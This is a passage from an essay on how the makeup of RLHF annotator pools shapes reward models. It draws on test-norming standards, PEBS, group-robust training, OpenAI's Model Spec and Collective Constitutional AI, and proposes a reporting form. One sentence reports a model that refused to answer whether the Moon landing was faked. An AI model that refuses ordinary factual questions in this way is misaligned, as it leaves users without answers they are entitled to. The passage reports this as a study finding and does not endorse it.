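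Ratings of chatbot responses pose the same difficulty. Suppose a strict annotator gives response A 40 out of 100, and a generous one gives response B 70. If the strict annotator's ratings average 30 and the generous one's average 75, A is ten points above its annotator's average and B is five points below, so correcting for those averages puts A ahead. But if the first annotator saw worse responses, the average of 30 was accurate, and the correction penalizes B for no reason. The College Board made this mistake until 1941 by resetting the SAT's average for every sitting.

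### Correcting annotators one at a time

*PEBS* presents a more careful correction for individual annotators. It starts with an ordinary reward model trained on everyone's choices, then fits a separate line for each annotator j:

rating = a_j × reward + b_j

The offset b_j shows how high the person's ratings are in general, and the slope a_j shows how much a better reward raises them. Someone who has rated only six responses gives a very unreliable line, so the method pulls each person's slope towards the average slope:

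corrected slope = ω × own slope + (1 − ω) × average slope

ω = τ² / (τ² + V_j)

τ² is the variance of true slopes between people, and V_j is the uncertainty in this person's slope. If a person's own slope is 10, the average is 6, and V_j is three times τ², then ω is 0.25 and the corrected slope is 7. As the person gives more ratings, V_j shrinks and the method gives more weight to their own line. It treats offsets the same way.

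The method was tested on held-out ratings from 1,394 PRISM participants. With one line for everybody, the typical error was 25.5 points out of 100. Separate lines reduced this to 23.7, and the corrected lines to 23.3, an improvement of 8.6% over the single line. When a whole conversation was held out, the improvement was 5.9%.

These gains are modest, and most of them come from the offsets, which capture the fact that some people give high ratings and others low ones. Correcting only the offsets gave a 7.5% improvement, and some gain remained even when the rewards were shuffled so that they carried no information. The method made predictions worse for 28% of participants. It also needs about five ratings from a person before it beats the single line, so it can't help with a new user.

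The correction almost never changes which response a person is predicted to prefer, just as new norms don't change the order of examinees on one test. Accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with or without it. But the correction does change the size of the reward differences, which can affect training. In one reinforcement learning experiment, the uncorrected reward collapsed once the language model had moved far enough from its starting point, while the corrected reward did not.

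The gains on PRISM also appeared with three reward models, but the method can fail badly. In a related experiment that replaced annotators with five qualities, such as coherence and verbosity, the correction reduced errors in predicted coherence by 42% with one language model, Phi-3, but more than doubled them with two others.

*PEBS* attributes most of the variation in people's slopes on PRISM to differences in values rather than noise. So a developer shouldn't treat a flat slope as a fault to remove, since the person may care less about what the reward model rewards. The method preserves these differences when it predicts a person's own ratings. But it also pulls estimates for people with few ratings towards the average, and if those people mostly come from underrepresented groups, their views will look closer to the average than they are.

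The method partly guards against the mistake in the strict-annotator example, because it compares each rating with the reward model's score for that response and not just with the annotator's average. But the reward model learned from the whole pool, so an annotator who notices a real fault that most others overlook will still seem too strict.

Norms for demographic groups would not have the same effect. Of six traits, including age, education and politics, only gender had a statistically reliable link to the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation.

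Ordinary comparisons need less correction than ratings do. When one person compares two responses, their offset affects both equally and cancels out. Their slope still matters, because someone with a steep slope makes more consistent choices.

### Training for the worst-served group

Another approach changes how much each group counts during training, without changing individual labels. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) train a language model to reduce the highest average loss of any group, rather than the average loss over all labels. They add each group's name to its prompts so the model can learn different preferences for different groups.

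Each group has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. After the model sees an example from group g, training updates that group's weight:

new weight = old weight × exp(η × (N / N_g) × loss)

N is the total number of examples, N_g is the number from this group, and η controls how quickly the weights change. The algorithm then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. Examples from a small group come up less often, and the factor N / N_g keeps the group from losing influence as a result. Groups that the model keeps predicting badly gain weight, so they have more effect on later training.

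Ramesh and colleagues tested group-robust training on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, they treated a country's most popular answer as the preferred response and a random other answer as the rejected one. In a small Google model, group-robust training led to lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-served country than ordinary training did, and made the countries' losses more equal. It shifted most of the weight to two countries. The model had predicted their answers worse than the others' even before preference training, so the difference didn't start there.

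This is a limited test of fairness between groups because it uses only the most popular answer in each country and ignores everyone who disagreed with it. Ramesh and colleagues also say that the method offers little benefit when groups are balanced and equally easy to learn, and that it can reduce average performance. They suggest a setting that balances fairness between groups against average performance, but leave open how to choose it.

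The method works differently if a developer leaves out the group names to get a single reward for everybody. Suppose everyone in group 1 prefers response A and everyone in group 2 prefers B. With 60% of labels from group 1, ordinary training puts A's reward about 0.4 above B's. Training for the worst-served group makes the two rewards equal, because any lead for A increases group 2's loss. The same happens if group 1 supplies 95% of the labels, so each group has equal influence, whatever its size.

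A high loss can also come from carelessness. Suppose group 2's annotators have no preference and choose at random. Their loss is lowest when A and B have equal rewards, and even then it is as high as group 1's. Any lead for A raises group 2's loss, so training settles on equal rewards, and the careless group cancels group 1's unanimous preference for A. The algorithm responds only to the size of the loss, so it can't distinguish a neglected opinion from careless labeling. Repeated labels from the same people would help to tell them apart.

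Some developers might prefer a separate reward function for each group. Ramesh and colleagues mention earlier work that does this and then trains one language model to serve the worst-off group according to those rewards. The difficulty is to decide which group is worst off. Suppose the groups' rewards are as follows:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
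| Group 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Writing A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time gives both groups an average reward of 4/3, which is the best possible result for the worse-off group. But the zero of a reward scale is arbitrary, so the developer could just as well have added 1 to all of group 1's rewards, and then the best policy would be to write B every time. A developer who compares groups this way is like the parents who compared old verbal and mathematics scores, since equal numbers on two scales need not mean the same thing. The developer must first choose a common reference point, such as each group's reward for the starting model's usual answers, and that choice affects which group gets its way.

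### Adjusting judges instead of examinees

The comparison with hiring and the NFL has an important limit, because in those disputes the person whose score changed also gained or lost the job or the money. An annotator has nothing similar at stake when a developer corrects their ratings. The correction changes the scores of responses, which affects the people who use the chatbot, and they may have little in common with the annotator.

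Reynolds's objection therefore doesn't apply directly to annotators. He was defending applicants who lost a place in a queue because of their race, and annotators are not competing for anything. Users could still object that a developer gives some people's judgements extra weight, but they would be objecting to unequal influence, not to how anyone scored on a test. Coyne argues that such weighting may suit annotators who provide evidence of a community's views or who represent the public, but probably not those who apply the designers' own judgement.

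A closer precedent is the marking of essays. To be fair to candidates, some exam boards adjust marks when one examiner is stricter than another. They can check the adjustment by having two examiners mark the same essay using a shared marking scheme that defines a good answer. Developers can also give the same responses to several annotators, but they have no agreed marking scheme for questions of taste or values, so they can't assume that the stricter annotator needs correcting.

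## Whether annotators should represent a population

An exam board can correct a strict examiner because everyone knows the examiner's job is to apply the board's marking scheme. Developers seldom say what an annotator's job is. Coyne distinguishes three possible jobs, which call for different people, checks and ways of combining labels. A pool that looks badly skewed for one job can therefore be suitable for another.

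### Three jobs for an annotator

Coyne calls the annotators' simplest job "extension". The designers know how they want the chatbot to behave but can't judge thousands of responses themselves, so annotators judge them as the designers would. If the designers disagree with a label, they can overrule it.

Annotators can also provide evidence, either about a fact or about what the public thinks. For a question about a drug dose, the developer should recruit people who know about drugs, and agreement among them is a sign of quality. To find out whether a swear word in a song lyric is offensive, the developer needs something like an opinion poll. Agreement is not a sign of quality in that case, because if the public is divided, accurate labels will be too.

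In the third job, authority, annotators decide how the chatbot should behave, and their decision gives the developer a reason to comply even if it disagrees. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A single worker from a freelancing site doesn't have this authority, but in Coyne's view a group could, if it is randomly chosen or representative and the developer has agreed to accept its decisions.

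| Job | Whom to recruit | How to check labels | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Against the designers' own labels | Usually a majority vote |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | By agreement between annotators | Usually a majority vote |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the public's views well | Not by agreement with each other or the designers | Keep the percentages |
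| Authority | A random, representative group | Not by agreement with each other or the designers | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a common default |

Annotators can infer their role from the wording of the instructions. Asking which response best fits company policy suggests extension, asking whether most people would be offended suggests evidence about public opinion, and asking whether the system should be able to produce a response suggests authority. OpenAI told its InstructGPT annotators to make sure that responses were helpful, truthful and harmless, but didn't make clear whose idea of harm to use. Coyne suspects that vague instructions like these help explain why annotators so often disagree. That is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment that changes only the instructions.

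### Can annotators represent both the designers and the public?

Coyne argues that authority and extension are inconsistent. Representatives of the public have to be independent of the designers, and a developer removes that independence when it selects people who agree with it or overrules those who don't.

InstructGPT is a useful test of this claim. The researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they screened applicants partly by agreement with their own labels. They were openly using annotators as an extension of their own judgment. If OpenAI had invited a representative sample of the public to apply and then screened them the same way, it would have been misleading to describe the annotators as the public's representatives.

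As in the earlier screening example, researchers who shared group 1's taste could put A first just by rejecting applicants from group 2. The researchers' taste would then have decided the result, even though the applicants represented the public. Coyne warns that a company making such a claim could also seem to pass responsibility for harmful responses to its annotators while keeping most of the control.

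So Coyne is right about any single judgement, but a developer can combine the two jobs in one project. It could test annotators' reading ability without testing their opinions. It could also set firm safety limits and let a representative group decide what the limits leave open. Coyne recommends a similar division, with separate annotation for separate qualities. Designers might choose the chatbot's tone because the chatbot is their product, while representatives decide whether it should take sides on political controversies.

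The developer then has to combine the results. Suppose it uses

total reward = 0.9 × designers' reward + 0.1 × public's reward

A response that leads by 1 point on the public's reward but trails by 0.2 on the designers' reward loses overall, because 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.08. The public's representatives would have a say but would rarely change which response wins. Coyne acknowledges that choosing the weights raises the original problem again, since someone must decide whether the designers, the evidence or the public should set them.

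InstructGPT also shows how extension can include evidence. OpenAI wanted annotators to work out what each customer wanted, so the designers' preference was partly to follow the customers' preferences. Coyne accepts this mixture. But the researchers' labels are then only an indirect check, because the researchers were also guessing what customers wanted.

### When a skewed pool is a fault

Of the 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered OpenAI's survey, 14 were under 35. If their job was extension, meaning to reproduce the researchers' judgements, the skew toward younger people is a flaw only if they do this less well. Coyne even expects a pool chosen for extension to resemble the designers. A more balanced pool of equally faithful annotators would produce the same labels, so anyone who objects to the labels should object to how much control the designers have.

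When annotations are used as evidence about facts, the annotators' knowledge usually matters more than their demographic balance. Suppose specialists are right 95% of the time and other people 60%, and their errors are independent. A majority of three specialists is right about 99% of the time, slightly more often than a majority of 101 other people (98%). Under Condorcet's jury theorem, larger groups become more reliable if each member is right more than half the time. If each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 people is wrong about 98% of the time.

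Background still matters when it affects what people know. Someone who uses a screen reader may spot a badly formatted answer that sighted annotators would miss. If 2% of users use screen readers, a proportional pool of 40 would include, on average, fewer than one of them. A developer looking for hidden faults should recruit several. Coyne therefore separates diversity, which means including a wide range of people, from representativeness, which means including them in proportion to their numbers.

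Proportions matter much more for evidence about public opinion. Suppose 30% of adults are under 35, and 30% of these younger adults find a lyric offensive, compared with 60% of older adults. Overall, 51% of adults find it offensive. In a pool where 74% are under 35, only 38% do, which reverses the majority verdict. The skew would do no harm if age made no difference to opinions about lyrics. A developer who knows the annotators' ages can correct for it by giving older people's labels more weight, provided the older annotators think like older people in general.

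If representation is meant to give annotators' judgments authority, a skewed pool is a fault even if it changes none of the results. Few people would accept a jury system that excluded women, even if a study found that women would have reached the same verdicts. The people left out had no chance to take part, and giving extra weight to the few annotators from their group doesn't fully repair that.

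Coyne would have people with knowledge judge factual accuracy, a sample of the public judge offensiveness, and representatives judge political controversy. The last assignment is the hardest to defend in Coyne's own example of whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Representatives may have a claim to decide what a chatbot discusses, but their vote can't change who won. If they voted for silence, they would be withholding a well-established fact from everyone else.

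One argument for leaving more decisions to the company is that it is plainly responsible for what its chatbot does if annotators only extend the designers' judgement. Giving decisions to a panel makes them more legitimate but leaves users less sure whom to blame. For a widely used chatbot, however, a few employees' control over politically sensitive answers seems a greater problem than that uncertainty, and a company can remain legally responsible for decisions it delegates.

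### Growth charts as references and standards

Even a perfectly representative pool of annotators shows only what people prefer, and a developer also needs a reason to train a chatbot on those preferences. Paediatricians make a similar distinction between a reference, which describes how a population is, and a standard, which sets out how it should be.

For decades, American doctors compared babies' weights with charts that described samples of American children. Most of the babies in the 1977 charts came from a single long-running study in Ohio, and most were fed formula. The charts that replaced them in 2000 used broader national samples but still included many formula-fed babies. Breastfed babies tend to gain weight more slowly after the first few months, so a healthy breastfed baby could seem to be falling behind.

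The World Health Organization (WHO) took a different approach in the charts it published in 2006. Its researchers measured about 8,500 children in Brazil, Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States, choosing children raised under recommended conditions, such as having mothers who breastfed them and did not smoke. They deliberately left out many ordinary children because the charts were meant to show how children grow in good conditions. In 2010 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to use the WHO charts for children under two.

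The distinction also changes what counts as out of date. The CDC left the latest survey's weights for children aged six and over out of its 2000 charts because children had become heavier. Including them would have made the charts a more current description of American children, but would also have made an overweight child look closer to normal. Similarly, if people grow used to flattering chatbots and begin to prefer them, newer preference data will describe the public more accurately without being a better guide to how a chatbot should behave.

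Developers fit a reward model as a reference, which describes what annotators preferred, but use it as a standard, which sets a target. They fit the Bradley–Terry model to the annotators' choices, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model toward the responses with the highest rewards. Doctors don't use growth charts this way, because they don't try to bring every child to the 99th percentile. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, a reward difference that predicts a 60/40 split is an accurate reference. But, as in the earlier example, training on that difference can make the language model write A almost every time, which no longer reflects how the annotators were divided. The developer therefore has to justify using the choices as a target, such as by showing that the annotators are experts or have authority to decide.

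The WHO chose children for its growth standards mainly by how they were raised, although it also removed some extreme weights. A developer who wants a standard could likewise choose annotators by the conditions in which they judge, giving them enough time, good sources and clear information about the user's request. Choosing annotators because they agree with the researchers is more like choosing babies who already have the desired weight. That is reasonable if the goal is to extend the researchers' judgments, but it can't provide independent support for the researchers' views.

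However, the WHO could publish a single set of charts because children in the six countries grew similarly. Differences between the sites accounted for only about 3% of the variation in children's length, compared with about 70% for differences between individuals at the same site. Well-informed annotators in six countries might still disagree sharply about religion or politics. Annotation under good conditions would then produce several standards, and someone would have to choose among them.

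### Written criteria

Developers can write down a standard instead of inferring one from people's choices. They may use a rubric, which lists the requirements for a particular task, or a constitution, which is a set of principles for an AI judge to apply. OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, a long document on how its models should behave.

Scoring responses against a rubric can remove the norming population. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) includes a test conversation in which a developer has set up a chatbot that must always reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. Under the rubric, only a single haiku complies. Most people might well prefer three, but the score is criterion-referenced, as in a driving test, so their preference doesn't affect it.

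In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI gives its reasons for writing criteria down. With a public document, users can tell whether a behaviour is intended or a mistake, and can argue with the rule behind it. Changes also have to be explicit. If a few annotators leave a pool and their replacements have different tastes, a reward model's ranking can change without anyone deciding to change it. OpenAI also argues that more intelligent models will still need written guidance, because intelligence doesn't settle how to trade one value against another.

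These are good reasons to prefer written criteria to an undocumented pool, but someone has to write the criteria. Dozens of OpenAI employees have contributed text to the Model Spec, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final changes. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users and developers who build on OpenAI's models can then adjust many of the defaults, but only within limits the company sets. In Coyne's terms, this is still extension. A few dozen employees have replaced a few dozen contractors as the people whose judgement matters most, although the public can now read what they decided.

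Something must also judge whether responses meet the criteria. OpenAI tests its models with 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the Spec. For each response, GPT-5 Thinking reads the Spec, the conversation and a short rubric, then gives a score from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliance. By this measure, compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI chose the pass mark of 6, and the top-scoring model was also the grader, which may have raised its score.

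Guo and Wolfe write that the grader should in theory need only the Spec, but that adding rubrics made it more accurate. To check the rubrics, people labelled sample responses as compliant or not and compared their labels with the grader's verdicts. When the two disagreed, reviewers considered whether the rubric, the grader or the human label was wrong. The labellers and reviewers therefore helped decide what the Spec means in practice.

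This work of interpretation matters more when the criteria are broad, because judges may often disagree about whether a reply shows care but will rarely disagree about whether it is a haiku. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents these values as guidance for situations that instructions don't cover. The company also removed most of its detailed style rules, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

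Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the five values often conflict and complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help much with difficult cases. He also objects to the removal of "love humanity" and "be curious", which he doesn't regard as merely stylistic. Still, he finds the new Spec similar to the old one overall, with its most serious prohibitions unchanged. The revision probably hasn't transformed how OpenAI's models behave, but the dispute shows that which values stay in the document can depend on what its writers consider mere style.

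OpenAI compares the Spec to a written constitution, which needs case law for situations its drafters didn't foresee. The comparison is apt, but it also supports the objection, because judges make case law, and an AI judge falls back on its earlier training, as with Anthropic's constitution. Written criteria reduce annotators' influence most when a program or a careful reader could check whether a response meets them, and least in disputes about values, where the choice of annotators matters most.

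### Asking the public

A company can respond to the objection about authorship by letting the public help write the criteria. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues tried this with Anthropic in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). They recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The survey company's tools didn't let them match by race. They excluded people who had never read or talked about generative AI, because earlier trials with such people had produced poor data.

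Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and rules that training couldn't implement, which left 275. Software then divided the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of support:

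consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72. One with 95% support in one group and 50% in the other scores only 0.475, even if the first group is so large that 90% of all participants agree. This scoring protects a minority much better than a simple majority vote would. The cutoff was about 0.723 only because that value gave the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

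The method favours rules that few people dispute. In the A/B/C example, if everyone in group 1 and no one in group 2 supports "give firm recommendations", and the votes are reversed for "never tell people what to do", both statements score zero. The constitution would contain neither, so the AI judge would have to settle the disagreement. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they also left the model to handle conflicts between the rules that passed.

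About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human feedback about helpfulness, so the annotators who gave that feedback influenced both models.

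The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It was also more willing to answer some controversial factual questions. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists are sure the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution.

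On political survey questions, the model trained on the public's rules matched Americans' opinions slightly less well than the other model, by two to three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's emphasis on impartiality. The lower match is a poor reason to call the exercise a failure, because people may want a chatbot to be neutral without being neutral themselves. The test compared the model's answers with people's own opinions, whereas the participants had been saying how they wanted the model to behave.

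Anthropic later added a disability rights principle from this exercise to Claude 3's constitution. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) used the public constitution to evaluate models trained on judgements from a representative panel.

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes an OpenAI exercise with about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four responses to each prompt, and explained their choices. The participants didn't read the Model Spec, which GPT-5 Thinking used to rank the same responses.

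People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of responses, random rankings would agree 50% of the time, so 80% suggests broad but not close agreement. Disagreements were most common on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI cautions that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how GPT-5 Thinking interpreted the Spec. The 80% figure therefore partly measures agreement between the participants and earlier annotators, whom OpenAI has not described.

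Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI's staff reviewed. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company revised its guidance on political content but did not adopt proposals on tailored political content and erotica. OpenAI had reason to be cautious, since people who judge one response at a time can't see risks such as mass political manipulation. But it kept the final decision and didn't ask participants whether the proposed wording reflected their views. In Coyne's terms, the participants gave evidence but did not exercise authority. Huang and colleagues' participants came closer to exercising authority because a fixed formula turned their votes into rules, although the researchers chose the cutoff and edited the text.

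With the October 2026 revision, OpenAI again asked the public where they disagree with its choices. An open invitation can bring in objections the company hadn't considered, but the respondents are self-selected, so their replies can't show how common an objection is.

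## What to report about an annotator pool

A skewed annotator pool is a fault for some annotation jobs and not for others, but outsiders can't tell that a pool is skewed unless the developer describes it. Test publishers have long had rules for describing their norm samples. AI researchers have also written rules for describing datasets, but most are voluntary and leave out facts that can change which response gets the highest reward.

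### What test publishers have to report

The main American rules for reporting norms are in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which NCME publishes jointly with the American Psychological Association and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). Under Standard 5.8 of the 2014 edition, norms should refer to clearly described populations, including the people with whom test users will ordinarily want to compare their own examinees. Under Standard 5.9, which *Norms and Standardized Scores* also quotes, the publisher's report on a norming study should give the exact population sampled, the sampling procedures, participation rates, any weighting, testing dates, descriptive statistics and the precision of the norms.

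A separate standard covers renorming. Standard 4.18 in the 1999 edition made publishers responsible for renorming a test "with sufficient frequency to permit continued accurate and appropriate score interpretations" for as long as the test stayed in print. The 2014 edition keeps this duty as Standard 5.11. Neither edition gives a number of years between renormings.

COTAN (2022), the committee that rates tests for the Dutch psychologists' association, does give one. It labels norms as outdated after 15 years without new research, and as unusable after 20. If the publisher doesn't give the year or period of data collection, COTAN rates the norms insufficient straight away. The 15-year limit partly reflects the Flynn effect, which COTAN puts at 4.5 IQ points over that time. For a test with a reliability of 0.91, the standard error of measurement is

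15 × √(1 − 0.91) = 4.5

After 15 years, old norms distort an IQ score by about as much as ordinary measurement error does, and in the same direction for everyone. COTAN calls its rule a balance between what is desirable and what publishers can achieve. The German rating system recommends renorming after eight years.

For decisions that are hard to reverse, such as hiring, COTAN rates a norm group of 400 people as good and one of fewer than 300 as insufficient. Size can't make up for poor sampling. COTAN will usually rate thousands of job applicants from one recruitment firm as insufficient for a national norm group, because nobody controlled who was in it. A publisher may weight up an underrepresented group by a factor of 2 at most. In the InstructGPT survey, 26% of respondents were 35 or older. If 70% of adults are in that age range, each older annotator would need a weight of 2.7, which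 is over COTAN's limit.

American reviewers judge a norm sample by asking questions instead of applying fixed limits. The Buros Center for Testing, which publishes reviews of commercial tests, asks how the publisher selected the sample, whether participation rates were appropriate, whether each subgroup has enough people, and how well the sample matches the intended population in age, region, culture and disability.

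The rules about judges fit annotators more closely, because judges also decide what counts as good. The Buros Center for Testing's *Standards for Accreditation of Testing Programs* (2017) cover panels that set pass marks. Panel members should know the subject and the examinees, and represent the people qualified to make the decision. The testing programme should tell them how it will use the pass mark and document how much their recommendations varied. COTAN also checks how a publisher selected and trained its raters and whether they agreed. Its rule on agreement suits annotators who judge facts, but not those whose ratings are used as evidence about a divided public.

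The Standards are being revised, and the three organisations have appointed 16 experts to lead the work, according to AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). The programme for NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) shows that the committee discussed its proposals with members in 2026, beginning with the foundations chapters on April 10. AERA and NCME jointly held a second session on proposed changes to the operations chapters, which contained the rules on norms in 2014. The committee was still inviting comments then, so the 2014 rules are the ones to use. Respondents to a survey by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, asked for the new edition to cover AI and machine learning, though they probably had automated test scoring in mind more than reward models.

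Timmerman, De Bildt and Urban (2025) argue in *The GRoNC* that test manuals still vary widely in what they report because the Standards are too general. They wrote a more detailed list of questions and revised it using comments from 11 measurement experts and 14 test developers. Publishers should address every item on the list and explain why they didn't meet any they missed.

Timmerman and colleagues also reviewed 40 books and articles on test scores, many of which didn't distinguish three populations: the people who may take a test, the people with whom a score compares them, and the people from whom the publisher drew its sample. Reward models involve three similar populations. A medical chatbot might have patients as its users, all adults as its target population, and annotators recruited from one freelancing site. A developer who writes only that the model reflects "human preferences"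 hasn't described any of these populations.

### What AI developers already document

Researchers have proposed several ways to document the people behind a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, first appeared in 2018 and includes questions about who collected the data, how they were paid and over what period. Bender and Friedman's data statements, also from 2018, include a section on annotators' demographics. CrowdWorkSheets, published by Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues in 2022, focuses on annotation. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for language technology, has a checklist that authors complete when they submit a paper.

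Since August 2025, the European Union has legally required companies that release new general-purpose AI models there to keep technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of their training content. A voluntary code of practice includes a form for the technical documentation, with an entry for the methods and resources used to annotate data.

| Scheme | What it covers about annotators | Force |
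|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | Who did the work, pay, period of collection | Voluntary |
| Data statements | Age, gender, ethnicity, native language, social status, relevant training | Voluntary |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Selection, platform, instructions, whether background may have affected labels | Voluntary |
| ACL checklist | Instructions, recruitment, pay, consent, basic demographics and geography | Authors must answer, but can answer "no" |
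| EU duties for general-purpose models | How the company obtained and selected its data; annotation methods in the code's form | Legal duty, but no demographics required |

Measured compliance varies widely. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), Xinyu Yang, Liang and Zou examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data and models. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. These rates cover whole descriptions, not just the part about annotators, and a completed section can still contain very little information.

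Commercial developers do worse. In 2023 the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by university researchers, included seven indicators about data workers, such as their location, pay and instructions. Ten leading developers averaged 17% on these. Their average overall score later rose to 58 out of 100 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025, although the indicators changed between those years. Chalkidis's audit found a similar decline.

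A developer could complete all these documents and still leave out facts that change a reward model's ranking. The schemes cover datasets or models in general, so they have no specific entries for the share of labels from each group, the models whose responses annotators compared, or the language model that the developer turned into a reward model.

### A proposed reporting form

The proposed form below combines the testing rules with those missing facts. Each item has a precedent in a norming case or a study of annotators.

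| Item | What the developer reports | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Whose preferences the rewards should reflect, and the annotators' job | Standard 5.8; Coyne's three jobs |
| Recruitment and screening | Where annotators came from, each entry test, its pass mark and the pass rate | The MMPI's hospital visitors; the artists' test for HPSv3 |
| Refusals and dropout | How many people were invited, started and finished, by group if possible | Standard 5.9; OpenAI's survey, with 19 replies from about 40 people |
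| Label share by group | Each group's share of labels as well as of people, and the share from the busiest annotators | Anthropic's 20 or so workers who supplied 80% of early data |
| Instructions | The full text, with the date of each change | The MMPI's move from cards to answer sheets |
| Dates | The first and last month of labelling | The Flynn effect; COTAN's rule on undated norms |
| Models compared | Which models wrote the responses, and how many each wrote | Shirali and colleagues on sampling; Llama 2's weekly batches |
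| Weights and filters | How labels were combined, weighted or discarded | Standard 5.9; Ali and colleagues on majority votes |
| Precision by group | The number of people and a margin of error for each group | The roughly 83 Asian Americans in the MMPI-3 sample |
| AI-supplied labels | The share from AI judges, and the rules on annotators' own use of AI | UltraFeedback; the MTurk workers who used language models |
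| Base model | The language model that became the reward model | Christian and colleagues on Llama and Gemma |

Dropout can change the ranking. In the A/B/C example, B comes first when group 1 supplies 60% of the labels. Suppose a developer recruits 60 people from group 1 and 40 from group 2 for work that is long and sometimes unpleasant. If 10% of group 1 and 35% of group 2 leave before labelling anything, 54 people from group 1 and 26 from group 2 remain. Group 1 now supplies 67.5% of the labels, just over the two-thirds threshold, so A comes first. A table of the people who were recruited would not show this change.

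The margin of error needs care because one annotator's labels tend to resemble one another. If n people give m labels each, and ρ is the correlation between two labels from the same person, the labels are worth about as much as

nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Suppose 20 people each judge 1,000 pairs in which a firm answer competes with a cautious one, and ρ is 0.2. Their 20,000 labels are worth about 100 labels from 100 different people. If 60% of the labels favour the firm answer, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, not the 0.7 points that 20,000 independent labels would give. Further labels from the same 20 people would barely reduce it. A developer who reports only the number of comparisons can therefore make a tiny pool look very precise.

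The developer should publish the form with the dataset or model. *Guidelines for the Revision and Use of Revised Psychological Tests* applies the same rule to tests, which should be released with adequate norms and supporting information. Reconstructing this information later is difficult, as Bracey found with the SAT's 1941 reference group.

### The form completed for two datasets

PRISM, with 1,500 participants, is one of the best-documented preference datasets. Meta's 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 are among the worst documented, although Meta published more about its methods than most companies do now.

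| Item | PRISM | Meta's comparisons for Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | UK and US adults for two census-matched samples; none for the rest | None named |
| Recruitment and screening | The research platform Prolific | Outside vendors for at least some of the work; unclear which tests applied |
| Refusals and dropout | 1,500 people completed the survey and 1,396 went on to hold conversations | Not reported |
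| Label share by group | Can be calculated; at most six conversations per person | Not reported |
| Instructions | Published; participants rated responses by their own standards | Summarised, with separate criteria for helpfulness and safety |
| Dates | November and December 2023 | Weekly batches, without dates |
| Models compared | 21 named models | Successive versions of Llama 2; numbers from each not reported |
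| Weights and filters | Individual ratings released, so users can choose their own | Mix of data sources described; no weights for people |
| Precision by group | Can be calculated; about six points either way for each national sample | Can't be calculated |
| AI-supplied labels | None by design; participants' private use of AI unknown | None described; annotators' private use of AI unknown |
| Base model | Depends on who trains a reward model | Llama 2 chat models |

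PRISM's six-point margin of error applies when a national sample, which has fewer than 250 people, splits evenly on a comparison. The margin would be much wider for a minority within that sample. Only 7% of participants dropped out between the survey and the conversations, and because they had already answered the survey, researchers can check whether they differed from the rest. Outside the two national samples, PRISM has participants from many countries, but they were not chosen to represent any particular population, so the whole dataset is not a representative sample of the world.

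The Llama 2 column has useful answers about the models and the training data but almost none about the annotators. Meta could probably fill many of the gaps from its vendors' payment records, which should show who worked when and how many labels each person supplied. Demographics would be harder to recover if nobody asked for them at the time.

The two columns also show that the base model, and often the weights, are specific to a particular reward model, while most other entries on the form describe the dataset. A developer who trains on someone else's comparisons, as Meta did with Anthropic's, should pass on the original form and add its own entries, so that the first group of annotators stays on record.

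### Privacy in small pools

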